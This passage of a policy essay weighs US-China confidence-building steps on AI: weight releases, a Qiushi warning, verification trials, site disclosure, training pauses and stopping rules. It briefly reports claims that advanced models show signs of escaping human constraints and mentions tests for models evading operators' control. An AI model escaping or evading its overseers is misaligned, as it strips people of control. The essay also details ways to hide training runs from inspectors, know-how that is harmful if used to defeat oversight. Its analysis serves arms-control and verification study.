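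Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). This makes the step easier to check than Anthropic's, because anyone can download the model and test how well it hacks. But they can't test the stronger version, so they have to rely on Moonshot's account of how much it gave up. Publication also makes the step less effective, because anyone with enough skill can train the missing material back into the model, and Moonshot can't then take the weights back.

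Moonshot had commercial reasons to act, since a Chinese developer that wants foreign customers benefits from looking careful, particularly when American officials accuse Chinese models of aiding criminals. If it hoped to impress Washington, it does not seem to have succeeded. Four weeks after the release, Bessent was still citing "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks as a reason for American companies to keep their lead.

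Moonshot does not appear to have asked anyone for a response, and there is no evidence that the Chinese government ordered the change. An American analyst could still infer that at least one leading Chinese company will accept a lower score to be safe, or to seem safe. Finding out whether Beijing would require the same of every Chinese company would provide much stronger evidence of its intentions.

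### A warning in Qiushi

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

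An exploitative government could have published the Qiushi essay without giving up anything it valued, but there are reasons to take the essay seriously. Officials read Qiushi to learn the party's line, so the essay's warnings reach the people who would have to carry out any restraint. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners had easier ways to do so. The essay is also consistent with Xi's call in Shenzhen for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

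One reason to doubt the essay's sincerity is that its title is about global governance, and Beijing wants global rules that it would help write and that Washington has rejected. A country that is behind in AI also has more to gain from a general slowdown than the country in front, so expressing alarm would serve China's interests whether or not its leaders felt it. Two months earlier, Global Times had also treated an American's call to slow down for safety reasons as a trick.

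Suppose an American analyst thinks there was a 30 percent chance that Beijing would publish such an essay if it were security-seeking, and a 20 percent chance if it were exploitative. If she was 50 percent confident beforehand that Beijing is security-seeking, she should now be 60 percent confident. This is a larger change than the Biden–Xi statement produced in the earlier example, because the essay was less expected. However, the figures are guesses, and a slightly more cynical analyst would not change her estimate at all.

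The essay is better evidence of what people in the party believe about AI. It counts against the idea that Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. A government that fears losing control of AI also has a selfish reason to want limits. But anyone who believes AI could threaten human survival must also believe it could be enormously powerful, and that power would attract an exploitative government. In the earlier example, an exploitative rival would not scrap bridging equipment worth 50 for a one in ten chance of a prize worth 1,000. If it came to see the chance as one in two, it would sacrifice up to about 182, so it would scrap the equipment.

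## Which AI moves could serve as probes without conceding decisive ground?

A government that wanted to choose a step in order to learn a rival's aims could ask five questions about it:

1. If the rival exploits the step, is the loss limited?
2. Can the first mover undo the step quickly?
3. Can the rival see that the first mover has carried it out?
4. Can the first mover see how the rival replies?
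5. Would a friendly reply require a large sacrifice from an exploitative rival?

Moves that risk little and can be reversed quickly protect the first mover. Making a move visible to the rival mainly serves Osgood's purpose, while its value as a probe depends on how the rival responds.

The table applies these tests to nine moves that Washington could make towards Beijing. The judgements are rough. The last two columns assume that Beijing replies with the same kind of step, except that it would respond to eased chip exports by buying the chips.

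| Move | Limited loss? | Quick to undo? | Can the rival see it? | Can the first mover see the reply? | Costly reply for an exploitative rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety test methods | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Report incidents first | Yes | Future reports only | Yes | Only if there is something to report | Sometimes |
| Invite experts to a verification trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |
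| Pledge no AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | The words only | The words only | No |
| Disclose large computing sites | Mostly | No | Yes | For large sites | Yes, if it is hiding some |
| Pause one class of training run until a set date | If short | Work restarts, but the time is lost | Only with access | Only with access | Yes |
| Ease chip exports | Only in small numbers | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
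| Release model weights | No | Never | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Halt training with no end date | No | Work restarts, but the lead may be gone | Only with access | Only with access | Yes, unless it can cheat |

### Moves that are easy to copy

A pledge not to attack critical infrastructure with AI is safe to make, because the first mover keeps its defences and can withdraw the pledge in a day. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe six hypothetical stages by which the United States and China might agree a treaty and act on it, though they do not present these as a recommendation. The first stage includes a joint promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections.

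In peacetime, an exploitative government would give up almost nothing by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and its rival would struggle to verify compliance. An intruder who plants hostile code in a power grid and leaves it dormant has not yet attacked anything. If an attack does occur, investigators may be unable to tell whether AI carried it out. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests making such commitments more precise by naming protected kinds of infrastructure and listing unacceptable uses of AI. That would make a breach easier to recognise, but signing would still reveal very little about a government's intentions.

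Sharing safety tests has more practical value. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes that the two countries compare ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators' control. But developers could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains. Research into how models work internally has also, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs that were no safer. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

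Neither type of rival has much reason to refuse free safety advice, and either could offer some of its own older tests in return. Sheehan thinks talks often show whether the other side has seriously studied a risk, but he describes this as confidence in its understanding, not its intentions. A poor discussion may reflect who attended rather than a lack of understanding. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

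Reporting an incident first is a better probe if the rival could not have learned of the incident any other way, because a candid report then gives away useful information. But if the rival reports nothing in return, the first mover cannot easily tell whether it is hiding an incident or has had none.

The main reason to exchange reports is to prevent accidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, similarly treats the September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel as a set of confidence-building measures, or voluntary steps to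 reduce misunderstanding. The agreement has no provisions for verification or enforcement and does not limit what either side can build.

Freeman's 2025 cost ratings help to identify easy moves, but they should be used with care when choosing moves to test a rival. Freeman rates talks on military AI and the use of military hotlines as low-cost for Beijing, and greater openness about military advances as high-cost. The ratings mostly reflect domestic politics and established policy, so they apply to a security-seeking government as well as an exploitative one. If both types of government would find openness equally difficult, a refusal would not help Washington tell which type it faced.

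### Opening a site to visitors

A verification trial comes closest to passing all five tests. Washington could fill a room with AI chips not needed for real work and invite Chinese experts to watch. In each round, the American hosts would secretly choose to train a small model or run a finished one, and the visitors would try to tell which, using instruments that both sides had examined. If the visitors were only guessing, they would get at least nine rounds out of ten right in about one trial in a hundred.

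The Americans would reveal no model weights and could cancel the next session at any time. They would take some risk, since visitors who learn how an instrument works may also learn how to fool it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes a key role in such exchanges for American national laboratories, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center. The center would be a natural host.

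Either type of rival could easily attend, and an exploitative one might be especially keen to look around. A return invitation would be more informative, particularly one to a working data centre. The American and Soviet governments exchanged such visits in 1988 to measure each other's nuclear tests.

Disclosing the locations and capacities of large computing sites goes further. Scher and colleagues place it in the second stage of the path they describe, along with advance notice of major training runs. In their version, both governments report confidentially each year without handing over weights or algorithms. To turn this into a probe, one government would deliver its list first and see what the other disclosed in return.

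The first mover cannot take back its list of sites, but a rival with satellites will already know about most of the largest ones. Each site's capacity and purpose are more sensitive, because they could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage. The rival's reply is useful because the first mover can compare it with its own intelligence. An exploitative rival that wants to keep a site secret has to guess whether the first mover already knows about it, and leaving out a known site would give the first mover evidence of concealment.

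### Chips, weights and halts

Washington can stop issuing export licences for chips such as the H200, but it cannot recall those already shipped. Letting Chinese customers rent the same chips in a data centre outside China would be easier to reverse, because the operator could cut off access in minutes, though the customers would keep any models they had already trained.

The response to a chip sale is easy to observe but hard to interpret, as the few orders for the H200 showed. Low sales may also reflect fear of tampering and hidden backdoors, American licensing conditions and security reviews, according to an analysis from Fudan University. High sales would show only that Chinese companies want good chips.

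Washington could instead ask for a safety measure in exchange for the chips. Sheehan opposes this because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures as a half-hearted concession will not make them work. Such a bargain would also be a poor test of China's intentions, since an exploitative China would promise more safety work to get chips that helped it catch up.

Releasing a model's weights is the least reversible move in the table, because a developer such as Moonshot can never take back the copies or repair a dangerous flaw in them. A rival could use the model the same day without responding. Chinese companies also publish weights for business reasons, so a Chinese release in return might involve no sacrifice.

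Temporarily withholding weights works much better as a probe. The developer can reverse the move at any time by publishing the weights, and anyone can see whether it has done so. But outsiders can't check whether the developer has secretly given the model to selected customers.

An open-ended halt to training risks too large a loss to serve as a probe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A halt without an end date also sets no point for judging the rival's response, and whoever ends it appears to be breaking a promise. Kennedy rejected uninspected moratoriums after 1961 for related reasons.

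A pause with a published end date avoids that last problem, because the first mover can resume work on schedule without accusing anyone. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing the most advanced work. Matching a pause would be a real sacrifice for an exploitative rival, but only if it actually stopped, and a training run is much harder to observe than a nuclear explosion.

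### What outsiders can verify

The biggest computing sites are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues say that satellites can spot a site with the computing capacity of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips by its size, electrical substations and waste heat. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 draw 7 megawatts before cooling.

Sites of this size are few enough for governments to examine one by one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites Pilz and Heim's estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, though the estimate probably missed some Chinese and company-owned ones. They put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. At the smaller sizes, an inspector looking for unusual power use would also have to rule out hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses.

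This affects which training runs a pause should cover. Researchers measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. On the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a government that wanted to complete a forbidden run in secret during a 30-day pause would need a hidden cluster of roughly this size:

| Smallest run the pause forbids | H100-equivalents needed | Power for the chips alone | How outsiders might find the cluster |
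|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 0.3 megawatts | Chip sales records and inspections |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 3 megawatts | The same, with some help from satellites |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 27 megawatts | Satellites and power use as well |

A pause on only the largest runs is therefore easier to verify than one that also covers smaller ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that 10²⁶ FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, and expected that figure to rise. The table is somewhat optimistic because newer chips do more work per watt. A cheat could also do part of a run during the pause and finish it later.

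The harder problem is that a rival may not need to hide a data centre to cheat, because from above, one training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Internet traffic may reveal the difference, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that an operator can prevent this by disconnecting the training network from the outside world. Scher and colleagues think reliable checks would at first require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. Tracking software in existing chips would not be secure against a determined government.

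Belfield describes a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The method would only work on chips the auditor knows about, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

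Some gaps remain even with inspectors. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect data centers hidden underwater. Advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, would make each site smaller and harder to find. Inspectors also cannot see a researcher's new ideas, so a rival could use a pause to work out how to train a better model with fewer chips, then start training as soon as the pause ended.

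Two governments could therefore verify today that most very large sites exist, and probably what happens at a few sites they had opened to each other. Because they could not verify that a whole country had stopped training, a sensible series of probes would begin with moves that let each side see more of what the other is doing.

### A sequence from Washington

Suppose Washington announces in January 2027 that it will take the first of the steps below. It publicly welcomes any response, while its analysts privately write down the reply they are looking for and how they will interpret silence.

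| American step | Reply sought | Deadline | Next step if it comes | Reading of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: a verification trial with Chinese experts present | An invitation to a similar trial at a working Chinese site | 15 April | The list of sites | Slightly bad |
| 1 May: a confidential list of sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents | A Chinese list that includes every large site Washington already knows about | 15 June | The pause | No change |
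| 1 to 30 July: no training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, with Chinese observers at one site | A matching pause in August, with American observers | 15 July | Talks on a longer limit | Slightly bad |

The analysts begin 50 percent confident that Beijing is security-seeking. For the first step, they estimate how likely each type of China would be to respond in three different ways:

| Response to the trial | Security-seeking China | Exploitative China | Confidence afterwards |
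|---|---|---|---|
| Invites Americans to a working site | 35% | 10% | 78% |
| Sends experts but offers nothing | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Does not respond | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If these guesses are right, attending without offering anything is a worse sign than staying away, because an exploitative government would be more eager to see what it could learn. Counting every Chinese visitor as a sign of progress would therefore treat some bad signs as good ones.

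Silence from Beijing means little, partly because Beijing doubts that American commitments will last. Before the May summit, NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy institute, judged that Beijing was unlikely to offer much even in return for a change in American policy on Taiwan, since it did not trust the change to last. Beijing could easily have the same doubt about a data-centre visit. If Beijing stays silent, Washington should follow Osgood and try another step of about the same size, perhaps reporting an incident, rather than send the list of sites.

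If Beijing invites the Americans, the analysts have to allow for mimicry before they judge the second step. An exploitative China that opened one site has probably decided to look cooperative, so it is likely to send a list too. Suppose it would send a seemingly complete list 40 percent of the time, no list 35 percent of the time, and a list that omits a site Washington knows about 25 percent of the time. For a security-seeking China, the figures might be 60, 35 and 5 percent. A seemingly complete list would raise American confidence that China is security-seeking only from 78 to 84 percent, and receiving no list would leave it unchanged. An omission would lower it to 41 percent.

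The pause is the most informative step but also the hardest to arrange. Washington would probably need its companies' consent or a new law. In return, it would ask China, which is behind in AI, to pause for a month and admit foreign observers. If Beijing paused without observers, Washington should treat that as little more than a statement. If Beijing refused to pause but offered other access, Washington should not conclude that China was exploitative, because a country that was behind and frightened would also hesitate to pause.

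### A sequence from Beijing

Freeman notes that in tense periods China has usually preferred to react to American initiatives, and that the stronger side is often the first to offer reassurance. A Chinese opening would therefore be unusual, which might make Washington take it more seriously. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that the Chinese government has not publicly set out clear aims for the dialogue and has let Washington shape much of the agenda.

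| Chinese step | Reply sought | Deadline | Next step if it comes | Reading of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: name emergency contacts and report an AI incident unknown to outsiders | An equally candid American report | 31 May | The infrastructure pledge | Almost no change |
| 15 June: list civilian systems that China will not attack with AI | A similar American list, and no new technology restrictions just before the next talks | 31 July | The delay in releasing weights | Slightly bad |
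| 1 September to 30 November: Chinese developers withhold the weights of new models that pass a set score on a hacking test | Advance notice of the largest American training runs, with Chinese observers at one site | 15 October | Talks on making both steps permanent | Slightly bad |

The first two steps draw on proposals by Xiao, who prefers to start with contact points in the relevant agencies and build up to a fuller crisis channel. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing should still be careful about what it infers from another badly timed rule, which could come from a department with its own timetable. NCAFP also describes steady pressure from Congress for tighter chip controls.

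American officials worry about powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. The third step, a rule covering every Chinese developer, would show those officials that Beijing was willing and able to restrain its own companies. The companies would lose some users during the three months but could publish everything on 1 December.

Beijing would want a reply that an exploitative Washington would dislike giving. Advance notice of American training runs fits, because a government trying to race ahead would not want its rival to know when the next big model was coming. But a security-seeking administration might also fail to give it. Beijing might start out 50 percent confident that Washington is security-seeking, and put the chance of notice at 30 percent from a security-seeking Washington and 10 percent from an exploitative one. Receiving notice would then raise its confidence to 75 percent,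 while silence would lower it only to 44 percent.

### When to stop

Each government should set its own stopping rules before the first announcement, because Osgood did not specify them. It needs different rules for silence from the rival, for signs of cheating and for a change in the technology.

If the rival does not respond, the first mover can continue with small steps, but it should limit how much advantage it gives up in total. Washington might decide, for example, that all its steps together may shorten its lead in AI by no more than one month. It should keep that figure private, because an exploitative rival that knew the limit could plan to gain the full month.

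If the first mover sees a sign of cheating during a pause, it should be ready to restart its own work within days to limit its loss, but take longer to decide what the sign means. Suppose Washington is 78 percent confident that Beijing is honest when its monitors report a forbidden training run. If the chance of such an alarm is 10 percent when China is honest and 31 percent when it is exploitative, Washington's confidence should fall to about 53 percent. That justifies suspending the pause and using the incident channel to ask for an explanation, but not treating China's bad faith as proved. Such suspicions can be mistaken, as in June 1963, when Kennedy briefly suspected Soviet atmospheric tests that Moscow does not seem to have carried out.

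The third rule covers events that make an earlier judgement obsolete. If either side discovers a much cheaper way to train models, or if inspectors lose access to a site, the first mover should suspend the next step until it has recalculated what it could lose. A government might publish its rules on cheating and access, since a rival is less likely to break a limit if it knows how the government will respond.

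It also matters who applies the rules. Officials who have spent a year promoting the programme will be reluctant to declare it a failure, and those who opposed it will be quick to see cheating. A separate group of analysts could hold the written predictions and compare them with what happened.

### Hawks and doves

Hawks object that any pause helps the country that is behind. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, thinks whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". On that view, losing even a little time is serious. In the same article, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute says people used to put China about seven months behind the United States, which implies that the gap may have narrowed since.

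The objection is strongest against an open-ended halt, which could use up the whole lead. A 30-day pause would use up at most a seventh of a seven-month lead, and less if research and smaller training runs continued. But if the true lead is only two months, the pause could use up half of it. In that case, Washington should leave the pause out or make it conditional on China pausing at the same time. A conditional pause would be a bargain rather than an initiative, but it would be safer. The objection is much weaker against a verification trial or a list of sites, because neither slows American work.

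The hawkish argument also has a Chinese version, in which a follower that stops when the leader stops stays behind, and one that stops first falls further behind. Beijing's proposed delay in releasing weights would avoid this problem because Chinese companies could keep training.

Doves think small steps waste scarce time. Thomas Greminger argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026) that the longer governments delay, the greater the risks and the lower the chance of containing them. Scher and colleagues add that waiting may make verification harder, as chips spread and AI begins to speed up AI research. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country. If both governments accepted that argument, they could skip the probes and negotiate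 a verified limit at once.

They should do so if they can. But even if restraint is rational, leaders in either capital may not believe it, and Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Small steps could also make a larger agreement quicker to reach, because any limit on training would need the instruments and experienced inspectors that a verification trial produces. This fits RAND's plans for future cooperation, which are based on the premise that keeping the option of engagement with China open serves American interests, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026).

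The doves are right that governments could use such steps to put off negotiating. A ministry can hold trials for years and call each one progress. The American sequence would take about seven months from announcement to the end of the pause, and the Chinese one nine months from its first step. Those are long periods in AI development, so neither government should wait for the results before it starts negotiating.
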